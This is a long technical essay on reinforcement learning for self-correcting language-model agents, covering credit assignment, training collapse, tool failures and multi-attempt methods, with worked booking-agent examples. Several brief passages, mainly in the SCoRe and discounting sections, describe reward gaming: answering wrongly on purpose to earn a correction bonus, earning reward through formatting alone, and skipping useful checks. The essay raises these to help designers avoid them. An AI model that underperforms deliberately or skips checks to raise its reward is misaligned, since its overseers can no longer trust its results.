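d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, tracked changes of plan throughout training. They trained three models with GRPO, saved copies along the way and had each copy answer the same problems many times. This gave them more than a million reasoning traces from mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles aside to free a car.

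A shift counted only if the trace contained both a cue such as "wait" and a material change of plan, such as a new method or a rejected hypothesis. GPT-4o classified the traces, and unclear cases counted as no shift. The method therefore misses any change of plan that occurs without such a cue.

Shifts occurred in 6.31% of all traces and did not become more common as training went on.

| Model and task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
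|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |

For the smallest model, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also report a combined accuracy of 2.57% with a shift and 16.44% without one. This comparison is misleading because about 83% of the traces with shifts came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved with or without a shift.

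The mathematics results are more informative, but hard problems can cause both shifts and wrong answers. Comparing answers to the same problem reduced the smallest model's accuracy gap between answers with and without shifts from 18 percentage points to about 8. The remaining gap doesn't show that shifts cause failures, because a model may be more likely to reconsider when an attempt is already going badly. On crosswords, the apparent benefit of shifts was no longer statistically clear after the same adjustment.

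The training was also much less extensive than DeepSeek's. The smallest model improved only from 31% to 35% in mathematics, and its answers were limited to 750 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with more than 32,000 for R1-Zero. The results are good evidence that training doesn't automatically produce useful shifts, but they provide little evidence about longer training with longer answers. The paper also gives conflicting shift rates for DeepSeek-R1, at most 0.25% in one place and 4.96% in another.

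In another experiment, the researchers asked the smallest model to reconsider each answer. Its accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, as it corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right ones wrong. The second pass also let the model write more, so the request to reconsider may explain only part of the gain. Still, a model may be able to make corrections that it rarely makes unprompted, and prompting for them could give reinforcement learning more corrections to reinforce.

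### Correction without outside feedback

Asking a model to reconsider has often made its answers worse. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) found that GPT-4's accuracy on school arithmetic fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of self-correction and to 89.0% after two. Some earlier studies found gains because they used the correct answers to decide when to stop, which kept the model from changing answers that were already right. With that help, GPT-4 reached 97.5%.

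Zhang and Stav and colleagues later found gains on some tasks, but Chen and colleagues still concluded in their July 2026 survey that self-correction doesn't reliably improve reasoning without outside information.

Weaker starting models might seem preferable because, in one study, they corrected a larger share of their own errors than stronger models did. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) gave three older models 500 arithmetic problems each and asked them to check the answers they had got wrong. GPT-3.5 corrected 45 of its 168 errors (26.8%), while DeepSeek-Chat, the strongest of the three, corrected 5 of 30 (16.7%). *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) repeats the result as a general finding about weaker and stronger models.

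DeepSeek-Chat made so few errors that three more corrections would have closed the gap, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence intervals also overlap widely (20% to 34% for GPT-3.5 and 6% to 35% for DeepSeek-Chat). Li suggests that stronger models make deeper errors, such as misreading the problem, but the evidence for this is weak because the models classified their own errors.

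Even if the difference is real, it isn't a reason to choose the weaker model. GPT-3.5 still had 123 wrong answers after correction, while DeepSeek-Chat had 25. These totals leave out any right answers that checking would have made wrong, because Li retested only the answers that were initially wrong.

Noticing an error and repairing it also turned out to be different abilities. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10% of its wrong answers when asked, yet corrected 29% when told to check its work. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% and corrected 27%. A designer who wants an agent that recovers from its errors should therefore measure how often the model completes a repair, as well as how often it notices a problem.

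### Demonstrating corrections or letting them emerge

If the starting model rarely corrects itself, the designer can first train it on demonstrations that include mistakes and their corrections. Researchers call this stage a warm-up. Its main risk is that the model also learns a poor way of searching from the demonstrations.

*To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) studied this trade-off in Countdown and Sudoku with small models trained from scratch. For each game, a backtracking model learned from the full records of a search program, including its dead ends. Another model learned only from correct solutions and could make several independent tries, and it succeeded if any of them was correct. With equal computing power, the model trained on solutions did better at Countdown and the backtracking model did better at Sudoku.

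The quality of the demonstrations explains part of this. The search program solved 98% of the Sudoku puzzles but only 57% of the Countdown puzzles, and the model that imitated the Countdown searches copied their inefficiency. Sudoku also takes many more steps, and Qin and colleagues found that backtracking helps more when the search is deep.

Reinforcement learning, tested only on Countdown, helped the backtracking model more. That model went on to solve nearly 70% of puzzles, far more than the program it had imitated, and found new ways to search. The model trained on solutions solved just over 40% on a single try, but its tries became so similar that extra ones helped little. Before reinforcement learning, it could already solve those puzzles within 64 tries, so the training had mainly made existing solutions more likely.

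Independent tries are also less useful to many agents than to a puzzle solver. A booking agent that makes 64 tries may buy several tickets, whereas an agent that backtracks before paying buys only one.

The best number of demonstrated corrections depends on the task. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, varied this number for Countdown, Sudoku and Arc-1D, in which the model must work out a rule that turns one row of numbers into another. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-3B had these accuracies:

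| Corrections in each demonstration | Arc-1D | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.1% | 38.9% | 14.4% |
| One | 86.9% | 69.7% | 0.0% |
| Two (five for Sudoku) | 86.1% | 60.8% | 28.9% |
| Three (ten for Sudoku) | 84.8% | 32.4% | 0.0% |

The two zeros for Sudoku show how unstable training can be, since a Llama model of similar size did best with ten corrections. Without warm-up, training on Sudoku stalled at a reward of 0.1, which the model could earn just by formatting its answer correctly. Demonstrations must also match their problems. When Cai and colleagues shuffled them among puzzles, later training became almost useless.

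The step a demonstration returns to also matters. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that the starting models could not backtrack meaningfully, so the researchers built a warm-up. The models learned most easily from demonstrations that returned to a promising earlier step and continued from there, and had more difficulty with ones that joined an arbitrary wrong attempt to a correct solution. For the booking agent, a good demonstration might go back to the last page that worked and choose another route from there.

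Warm-up has also helped agents on realistic websites. *WebAgent-R1* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trained two models on 9,460 demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning with final-goal reward. Qwen2.5-3B solved 6.1% of the 165 test tasks before training, 20.0% after the demonstrations and 33.9% after reinforcement learning. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 8.5%, 20.6% and 44.8%. The demonstrations taught basic skills such as reading web pages and using the available actions, so these gains don't show that the models learned to correct mistakes.

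A strong starting model may not need a warm-up on demonstrations before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used thousands of demonstrations to train the later model DeepSeek-R1, mainly because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. An early version of R1 trained on these demonstrations scored 59.0% on AIME. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 74.0%, still below R1-Zero's 77.9%. The training runs differed in other ways, so the demonstrations may not explain the whole gap.

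### Sampling the starting model

Before choosing a warm-up, the designer can run the starting model on the task and count its successes and corrections. The prompt, software, turn budget and randomness should be the same as in training. The prompt alone can greatly change the result. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five mathematics benchmarks when it was given only the question, but 0.0% with the prompt format used for R1-Zero.

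The designer might run 50 typical tasks 16 times each and count how many tasks the agent solves at least once. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reports that training fails if the tasks are too hard for the starting model to explore. Tasks that the agent always solves also help little, because there are no failures to compare with the successes.

To count corrections, the designer can look for visible errors in the trajectories, such as a failed payment or a search with no results. For each error, the designer records whether the agent changed its next steps without being told to, and whether it then got past the problem and reached the goal. Automatic retries by the surrounding software don't count. Reading some trajectories in full also helps, because an agent may write "wait" and carry on as before, or change its plan without comment.

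A count of zero doesn't prove that the agent never makes corrections. If it makes none after n independent errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, or about 1% for 300 errors. Errors on the same task tend to be alike, so the real uncertainty is greater.

If the agent sometimes solves many of the tasks, and some of those successes include corrections, training on final-goal reward can begin without a warm-up. If it succeeds only when nothing goes wrong, it is better to start with demonstrations of the missing corrections. If it hardly ever succeeds, it needs easier tasks or demonstrations of the whole task. An agent that often changes its plan without success probably needs examples of which alternatives work, not more examples of changing plans.

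The measured rate also helps the designer decide how many attempts to make at each task. If 1% of attempts contain a successful correction, the agent needs 69 attempts to have an even chance of producing at least one, compared with 14 if the rate is 5%.

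## Turning one final score into learning over many steps

An attempt produces one score, and perhaps 20 actions could have led to it. The simplest method gives every action in the attempt the same credit or blame, and relies on comparisons among many attempts to separate the actions that helped from those that didn't. More elaborate methods also use only the final score, but can give different amounts of credit to different actions within an attempt.

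### One training update

GRPO, which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematics, takes the simple approach. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, write it out for agents that act over several turns. The policy makes G attempts at the same task, and attempt i receives a final score Rᵢ. Its advantage is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G),

where mean is the average score in the group and std is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores vary. If 2 of 8 attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success then has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58.

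Training adjusts the model's weights to increase

J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|τᵢ|) Σₜ min[ρᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ].

Here τᵢ is the trajectory of attempt i, |τᵢ| is its length in tokens, and t indexes those tokens. The ratio ρᵢₜ is the probability of token t under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that made the attempt. The clip function limits this ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Every token in an attempt has the same advantage, so training makes everything the agent wrote in a successful attempt more likely and everything it wrote in a failed one less likely.

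Clipping limits how far one batch of attempts can move the policy. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token had a probability of 30%. J stops rising once the probability reaches 36% in a successful attempt, or falls to 24% in a failed one. These limits are useful because the attempts came from the old policy and are poor evidence about a very different one. The next update starts from new attempts, so a probability can still change a lot over many updates. Many versions of GRPO also subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from a reference model, usually the starting model.

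The factor 1/|τᵢ| matters for recovery, because an attempt with a mistake and a repair is longer than one that goes smoothly. If an attempt is twice as long, each of its tokens gets half the weight. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group, which gives every token the same weight.

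### How a repair earns credit without a label

Suppose the booking agent sometimes swaps the day and month of travel, so the site finds no trains. The agent can repair the error by correcting the date, or repeat it by submitting the same date again. A quarter of the 280 attempts in the table succeed.

| What the agent did | Attempts | Successes | Success rate | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
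| Entered the right date | 140 | 42 | 30% | +0.12 |
| Entered the wrong date | 140 | 28 | 20% | −0.12 |
| Wrong date, then repaired it | 60 | 24 | 40% | +0.35 |
| Wrong date, then repeated it | 80 | 4 | 5% | −0.46 |

Each average advantage is the success rate minus 25%, divided by 0.433. For the repair, this is (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +0.35. Training therefore makes the agent more likely to correct the date when the site finds no trains, and less likely to resubmit the wrong one, without anyone having to label the wrong date as an error or the correction as a repair.

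The credit is right only on average. Of the 70 successful attempts, 28 include the wrong date, and in each of them the error receives +1.73 like every other action. In 36 attempts the agent repairs the date but fails later for another reason, so the repair receives −0.58. This example has 280 attempts in one group, but real groups often have 8 or 16. A single update can therefore easily reinforce the error or discourage the repair, though the correct pattern emerges over many updates.

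Training discourages the error less as the agent gets better at repairing it. The success rate after a wrong date is 5% plus 35% times the share of errors that the agent repairs. When that share rises from 3 in 7 to 5 in 7, attempts with a wrong date succeed 30% of the time, as often as attempts with the right date from the start. Training then stops discouraging the error, and the agent may settle into making it and fixing it. This happens early in the example because repaired attempts succeed more often than those with the right date from the start, perhaps because the agent also checks the other fields when it goes back. If both succeeded equally often, training would stop discouraging the error more gradually.

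### Discounting long successes

A discount for long attempts restores some of that pressure. Moonshot AI used one for Kimi-Researcher. In a correct attempt with T steps and a final reward r, step i receives

r × γ^(T − i),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Moonshot doesn't give its value. With γ = 0.95, the first step of a 10-step success receives 0.63 and the first step of a 20-step success receives 0.38, though the last step of each receives 1.

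Suppose the booking agent enters the date at step 4. The booking takes 10 steps if the date is right, and 13 if it is wrong and the agent repairs it. Entering the right date then receives 0.74, and entering the wrong one receives 0.63. A successful repair still earns a reward, but the error before it earns less than the correct action would have.

The discount also penalizes useful checks, because each check adds a step. An extra step late in the attempt reduces the reward for all the earlier steps by 5%. If the agent succeeds 60% of the time without a check, the check has to raise that to more than 63% to increase the expected reward for those steps. A γ that is too low could therefore train an agent to skip the checks that reveal its errors.

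### Comparing actions in the same state

GRPO compares every attempt with the group average, even after the chance of success has changed. Once the booking agent has entered the wrong date, its chance of success is 20%, but GRPO still compares what it does next with the 25% average. PPO, an older algorithm, trains a second model called a critic to predict the final score from each point in the attempt. This requires more computation, and the critic may not be accurate enough. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) found that a critic can predict final scores well overall and still become less reliable at ranking actions, especially those far from the end of the attempt.

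Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, make a local comparison without a critic. Their method, GiGPO, uses the fact that attempts at the same task often pass through identical pages or rooms. It collects all the actions from one such state and compares the discounted final rewards that followed them. The total advantage of an action is

advantage of the whole attempt + ω × advantage within the state,

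where ω sets the weight of the local comparison. Feng and colleagues set it to 1.

On the page with no trains, the average success rate is 20% and the standard deviation is 0.4. Without the discount, repairing the date has an average local advantage of +0.50 and repeating it has −0.38. Adding these to the GRPO figures gives +0.85 and −0.84, so the agent gets a much stronger signal about which action to choose.

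Feng and colleagues illustrate the method with WebShop, a simulated shopping site. One agent opens the second search result, finds that it is the wrong item, goes back, opens the first result and buys it. Another agent moves to the next page of results and never finds the item. If γ is 0.95 and the purchase is the first agent's fourth step, the returns for the three choices on the results page are 0.95 for the first item, 0.86 for the second and 0 for the next page. GiGPO ranks the choices correctly, but opening the wrong item gets nearly as much credit as opening the right one because the agent later corrected its mistake. Without a discount, the two would get equal credit.

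*PTGPO* (2026) makes this objection in general terms, arguing that comparing final results mixes the credit for an action with the credit for later decisions. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) describes an attempt at a household task in which GiGPO gave its highest credit, +8.10, to a detour. Chance can also produce such errors in small groups, and *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) found GiGPO sensitive to small or unbalanced groups.

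Despite these errors, the method improved results considerably. Feng and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 with 8 attempts per task and averaged the results over three training runs. The version of GiGPO in this table doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

| Model and method | ALFWorld (household tasks) | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, PPO | 54.4% | 51.5% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO | 72.8% | 56.8% |
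| 1.5 billion parameters, GiGPO | 86.1% | 67.4% |
| 7 billion parameters, PPO | 80.4% | 68.7% |
| 7 billion parameters, GRPO | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| 7 billion parameters, GiGPO | 90.2% | 75.2% |

The extra calculations took about half a second of a six-minute training iteration. But an action can't be compared locally if no other attempt reached the same state. *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (2026) found that this was true of 30% to 36% of steps on ALFWorld throughout training. In another reproduction, *BiPACE* (2026) found that 34.2% of the groups contained only one action early in training and 20.7% late in training. Unmatched states are probably more common on live websites, where a changed advertisement or timestamp can make two otherwise identical pages look different. When no states match, GiGPO is the same as GRPO.

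### Credit in hindsight

Another way to divide the credit is to compare how common an action is among successful attempts with how common it is overall. In the example, the agent repairs 3 of every 7 date errors overall. In the 28 successful attempts that include a date error, it repairs 24, or 6 of every 7. The repair is twice as common among the successes, so its hindsight ratio is 2.

In *GraphHCA*, Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) prove that under certain assumptions this ratio equals the chance of success after the action divided by the chance before it. They use the ratio's logarithm as the credit for the step.

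| Action | Chance of success before | Chance after | Ratio | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the right date | 25% | 30% | 1.2 | +0.18 |
| Enter the wrong date | 25% | 20% | 0.8 | −0.22 |
| Repair the date | 20% | 40% | 2.0 | +0.69 |
| Repeat the date | 20% | 5% | 0.25 | −1.39 |

This credits the error and the repair separately, even within a single attempt. A good repair also gets positive step credit in an attempt that later fails, if other attempts succeeded from the same point. To estimate the chances, Zhu and colleagues combine all the attempts at a task into one graph, merge identical states and work backwards from the final results. They then compare the step credit among actions from the same state and add the result to the advantage of the whole attempt.

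The proof assumes that an action in a given state always has the same result, and that the chance of success depends only on the current state. A payment server that fails at random violates the first assumption, and having few turns left violates the second. On ALFWorld, which is more orderly than the web, GraphHCA scored up to 24.6 percentage points higher than GRPO and up to 4.7 points higher than the best competing method with step-level credit.

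*From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, conference paper, July 2026) assigns credit without needing identical states. An encoder turns each situation and action into a list of numbers, so that actions with similar meanings end up close together. The method then gives more credit to the agent's current actions if they resemble those in successful attempts. Two searches with the same meaning but different wording can thus share evidence. This makes the credit less noisy but introduces some bias. For instance, a date with the day and month swapped may get too much credit because it looks very similar to the correct one.

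Jiang and colleagues tested two versions on questions that require searching. The online version takes its successful attempts from the current training batch, while the offline version uses a fixed collection made earlier with the starting model. With a 3-billion-parameter model, GRPO averaged 34.7%, the online version 37.5% and the offline version 39.2%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the averages were 39.5%, 44.1% and 43.9%, in the same order. The offline version can still learn when every new attempt fails, because it can compare them with earlier successes, but it can't help a model that has never succeeded.

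A language model can also evaluate its own actions in hindsight. In *RELACE*, Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026) have the model calculate the probability of an action twice, first from the input it had when it acted and then with the final observation added. Actions that become relatively more likely get more of the final reward. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which describes an earlier method of this kind, cautions that small models may evaluate their actions less precisely.

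Chakrabarti and Indurthi trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that scored 96.4% on ALFWorld and 79.4% on WebShop. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.6 Sol, without training on these tasks, scored 86.0% and 25.3%. Chakrabarti and Indurthi also report beating GiGPO by about 5.5 points on both tests, but they took GiGPO's scores from another paper. Those scores were 4 to 6 points higher than the ones Feng and colleagues had published for the same model size. Differences between training set-ups can therefore be as large as the apparent gain from a new method.

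### Groups that teach nothing

The formula for the advantage shows why tasks that the agent always or never solves are of little use: when every score in a group is the same, every advantage is zero. With a success rate of p and 8 independent attempts, the chance of a mixed group, with at least one success and one failure, is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

| Success rate | Share of groups with both successes and failures |
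|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 25% | 90% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 95% | 34% |
| 99% | 8% |

At a success rate of 1%, about 92% of the groups provide no learning signal. More attempts per task help, but even with 64 attempts, only 47% of groups contain both successes and failures. With a fixed budget, more attempts at each task also mean fewer different tasks. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues tried different balances between the two on a box-pushing puzzle and tested the agents on related tasks. Four attempts per task gave the best results overall, better than 1 or 32.

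Dividing credit more finely doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Learning from Viable Failure Prefixes* (2026) points out that GiGPO's local comparisons also disappear when all the attempts from a state end the same way. RELACE divides up the final reward, so it has no credit to assign when that reward is zero.

When an agent succeeds at a hard task, GRPO gives that success a large weight. A single success in 8 attempts has an advantage of +2.65, compared with +1 for each success when half the attempts succeed. This helps the agent learn from rare recoveries, but it also magnifies the effect of lucky guesses and errors in the checker. Feng and colleagues found that GiGPO did better on harder tasks, including WebShop, without the division by the standard deviation. On easier tasks, the division made little difference.

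Wu, Sun and colleagues tested how the difficulty of the training tasks affects the result. They used TravelPlanner, where an agent has six search tools to plan a trip that meets a budget and other requirements. Untrained models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters solved none of the test tasks, so the researchers first trained them on 1,198 successful demonstrations. The larger model then solved 12.2% of them. Next, the researchers trained copies of this model with reinforcement learning on 1,000 tasks of different difficulty.

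| Training tasks | Success on the test |
|---|---|
| Easy only | 45.3% |
| Medium only | 41.1% |
| Hard only | 25.9% |
| Mixed, in the ratio 4:3:3 | 49.9% |

The agent trained on hard tasks did badly even at basic requirements, such as keeping its plan logically consistent, presumably because it rarely succeeded during training. The agent trained on easy tasks learned these basics but was worse than the agent trained on a mix of tasks at meeting many requirements at once.

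These agents trained first with a reward that gave partial credit for meeting some of the requirements, then with a pass-or-fail reward. Partial credit at the end of an attempt is still a final score, and it can distinguish between two failed plans. The best reward with partial credit beat a pass-or-fail reward used throughout by only 1.1, 3.3 and 1.9 percentage points for models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

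A task that is useful at the start of training may become too easy later. Designers can remove such tasks by measuring success rates again during training. Moonshot also screened the questions for Kimi-Researcher, using repeated attempts at each one to find and discard the trivial ones.

### The echo trap

Training can also break down after early progress. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained small models on four tasks, including a choice between two gambles, a walk across slippery ice called Frozen Lake, and Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back. On several tasks, success rose and then collapsed. The agents reasoned in varied ways early in training, but later they repeated the same phrases and choices whether or not these still worked.

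The agent learns from its own attempts, so a phrase that happened to appear in early successes becomes more common in the next batch and again appears in many of the successes. Alternatives, including rare ways of repairing a plan, gradually disappear, a pattern researchers call the echo trap.

The best early warning of collapse was a fall in the standard deviation of rewards among attempts at the same task. When the researchers trained with PPO on Frozen Lake, this measure dropped sharply at step 40, while the average reward didn't collapse until about step 90. On Sokoban, both fell together near step 10, so the warning didn't come in time. A fall can also be a false alarm, because rewards vary less when an agent has mastered its tasks. Sudden changes in entropy, a measure of how varied the model's output is, were another warning.

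The size of the updates spiked later, at step 90 on Frozen Lake, 110 on Sokoban and 170 on the gambling task. By then the agent was unlikely to recover, but a designer who regularly saves copies of the model can return to one from before the spike.

The main remedy is to train on the tasks where results vary most. On Frozen Lake, PPO became unstable after about 100 steps. Training on only the 75% of tasks with the most varied rewards delayed this to 140 steps, and training on only 50% prevented it. GRPO benefited less. The researchers also removed the KL penalty and raised the upper clipping limit. With the usual limit, a token's probability can rise only from 1% to about 1.2% in one update, so a higher limit lets the agent adopt a rare but successful repair sooner. Collecting new attempts for every update also worked better than reusing old ones for 5 or 10 updates.

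The tasks were simple and most of the models were very small, and training on WebShop didn't collapse. PPO stayed stable longer than GRPO on Sokoban and the gambling task but not on Frozen Lake, so changing the algorithm doesn't reliably prevent collapse.

### Reasoning that stops depending on the task

An agent's reasoning can also become useless while still looking varied. The booking agent might write "I will check the details and choose the best option" in a hundred different ways, on the search page, on the payment page and after an error. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, call this template collapse. Entropy often fails to reveal it, as this identity shows:

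H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X).

X is everything the agent has seen and done so far, and Z is the reasoning it writes next. H(Z) is the total variety of the reasoning. H(Z | X) is the variety when the agent reasons repeatedly from the same input, which the usual entropy measures track. I(X; Z), the mutual information, measures how much the reasoning depends on the input. Mutual information can fall to zero while H(Z | X) stays high. The agent then can't use an error message to revise its plan, because the message doesn't affect its reasoning.

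To detect this, Wang, Gui and colleagues take the reasoning from a batch of different inputs and calculate how likely the model would be to write each piece of reasoning after each input. They then count how often the input that actually produced the reasoning gives the highest probability. With 64 inputs, reasoning that ignores its input would match 1.6% of the time. In their experiments, this matching rate fell well before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high. A designer could use the same test on pairs of inputs that differ only in an error message.

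Across training runs, the best measure of this kind correlated with success at +0.39, while entropy measures correlated at between −0.11 and −0.14. A correlation of 0.39 is too weak to predict how a particular run will end, but the measure is still worth tracking alongside the success rate.

Wang, Gui and colleagues trace the collapse to groups whose scores hardly vary. For these groups, the part of the update that depends on the task is close to zero, but the KL penalty and the bonus for varied output still apply at full strength. These two terms change the agent in much the same way on every input, so over many updates they reduce the differences in how it reasons about different situations. Training on such groups can therefore harm the agent as well as waste computation.

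To test this explanation, the researchers sorted groups of attempts at Sokoban by how much their rewards varied and trained four agents, each on a different quarter. From most to least varied, the agents' success rates were 21.1%, 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0%. The measure of dependence on the input fell from each quarter to the next, from 0.95 to 0.73. The experiment supports the link with reward variation, although tasks with little variation may also be less useful for other reasons, such as being too hard.

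Their remedy is similar to the one for the echo trap. At each update, they rank tasks by how much their rewards vary and keep the top-ranked tasks that together account for a set share of the total variance, such as 90%. With PPO and a 3-billion-parameter model, this raised the best success rate from 12.9% to 28.9% on Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% on Frozen Lake. With GRPO, it raised the rate on Sokoban from 12.1% to 21.1% but lowered it on Frozen Lake from 70.9% to 67.9%.

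Filtering helps most when some tasks have much more varied rewards than others. If reward variance is similar across tasks, filtering mostly discards useful data. To judge before training whether filtering will help, Wang, Gui and colleagues suggest dividing the standard deviation of the tasks' reward variances by the mean of those variances. Filtering helped in two settings where this ratio was above 1, but reduced the success rate by 5 percentage points in one where it was 0.33.

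In the study by Wu, Sun and colleagues, discarding groups with identical scores raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate from 30.1% to 36.9%. But it lowered the rate from 48.2% to 45.6% with 3 billion parameters and from 62.8% to 58.4% with 7 billion. So filtering is worth trying when a weak agent produces many such groups, but may be unnecessary for a stronger agent.

Filtering also depends on the agent's actions causing the differences in reward. On Frozen Lake, the researchers increased the chance that the ice would move the agent at random. Filtering helped when this chance was 50% or less, but not at 80%, where the differences in reward were mostly due to luck.

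### Tool failures during training

Unreliable tools add the same kind of luck. In March 2026, Wu, Sun and colleagues published an experiment with 3-billion-parameter agents in which each tool call during training had a fixed chance of returning a message that the tool was unavailable. They trained agents with failure rates from 0% to 10% and tested them all with working tools.

Failure rates up to 5% made little difference to the final results. At 10%, the agent learned more slowly and less steadily and did clearly worse on the test. The study didn't try rates above 10%, and the limit of about 5% comes from one model on one set of tasks.

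A 10% tool failure rate can be so damaging partly because each attempt makes many tool calls. The successful demonstrations for these tasks averaged 9.2 calls. An attempt of that length has a 38% chance of at least one failure when 5% of calls fail, and a 62% chance when 10% fail. In the worst case, every failure ruins the attempt. A 10% failure rate would then cut the success rate after the date error from 40% to 15% for agents that repair the error and from 5% to 2% for those that repeat it, shrinking the gap that training relies on from 35 percentage points to 13. An agent that can work around failures loses less, but it may not have that ability early in training.

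The same failure rate per call affects more attempts when tasks are longer. If each call has a 5% chance of failing, an agent that makes 50 calls has a 92% chance of at least one failure, so a designer should consider failures per attempt as well as per call. It makes sense to start with reliable tools and add failures gradually once the agent succeeds often enough to learn from them. The agent may also learn to give up on a tool too soon if it gets a "tool unavailable" message when a second try would usually work.

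## Training over several attempts so that a failure informs the next try

In ordinary GRPO training, each attempt at a task starts without any record of the others. Suppose the booking agent finds out in one attempt that the travel site's payment page is broken. Knowing this would help in a second attempt, but the agent has no access to it, and the first attempt gets the same negative advantage as a failure that revealed nothing. The agent therefore has no incentive to look for information that would help it next time, or to learn how to use it. Newer methods train on linked attempts, in which the agent can read about its earlier failures.

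### Why a model may stop revising

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to answer each question twice, with no feedback in between. If training simply rewards a correct second answer, the model tends to learn to give its best answer first and then repeat it with hardly any revision. This works as well on the training questions as learning to revise, and it is easier to learn because any change risks spoiling a right answer.

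Their method, SCoRe, counters this in two stages. The first stage rewards only the second answer, while a strong KL penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the starting model. To earn more, the model has to improve its revisions. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second:

α × (r₂ − r₁),

where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two answers and α is a positive constant. Repairing a wrong answer earns the bonus, spoiling a right one costs the same amount, and repeating an answer earns no bonus. A designer who copies this should apply the bonus to the second answer alone. If a large bonus also counted towards the first, the model could earn the most by answering wrongly on purpose and then correcting itself.

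On MATH, a set of competition problems, the second answers were 4.4 percentage points more accurate than the first. The model repaired 14.5% of its wrong answers, compared with 9.5% for the starting model, and the rate at which it spoiled right ones fell from 15.8% to 1.4%. Most of the improvement came from leaving right answers alone. Kumar and colleagues also trained a model to imitate pairs of wrong and corrected answers. That model was nearly as good as SCoRe at repairing a fixed set of faulty programs, but it was worse than the starting model at revising its own programs, which supports training a model on its own mistakes.

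### Rewarding a failure that helps the next attempt

An agent's failed attempt also leaves a record of how the environment responded. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses this record in LaMer, a method that trains an agent on sequences of up to three attempts. Every attempt in a sequence starts from the same state, and the sequence ends when one succeeds. As in Reflexion, the agent writes a reflection after each failure and can read it in the next attempt, along with the records of earlier attempts. But LaMer also updates the model's weights, so the agent can get better at learning from its failures.

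LaMer passes later rewards back to earlier attempts. The return for action t in attempt n is

gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ + γ g₀⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ + γ² g₀⁽ⁿ⁺²⁾ + …,

where gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ is the reward from that action to the end of the same attempt, and each g₀ is the reward for a whole later attempt. The discount γ is normally 0.6. Suppose the booking agent succeeds on its third attempt, and ignore any discount for steps within an attempt.

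| Attempt | What the agent does | Own score | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Resubmits the broken form until its turns run out | 0 | 0.6² × 1 = 0.36 |
| 2 | Tries the railway's site but swaps the day and month | 0 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.60 |
| 3 | Uses the railway's site with the right date | 1 | 1.00 |

Ordinary training would give the first two attempts a return of 0. The reflections also earn reward, and the one before the third attempt gets credit for that attempt's success. The paper describes this reward in one place as coming from the next attempt and in another as coming from all later attempts. The first reflection led to another failure, so it gets nothing under the first description and a discounted share under the second.

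These returns can make it worthwhile to explore. Suppose the agent can buy from a familiar site, which succeeds 30% of the time and teaches it nothing. Alternatively, it can spend most of its first attempt comparing sites. It then succeeds only 20% of the time, but each later attempt succeeds 60% of the time. The expected returns are

- familiar site: 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.36 × 0.7² × 0.3 ≈ 0.48
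- comparing sites: 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.36 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.6 ≈ 0.56

LaMer therefore favours comparing sites, while ordinary training favours the familiar one. If γ were below about 0.35, LaMer would also favour the familiar site.

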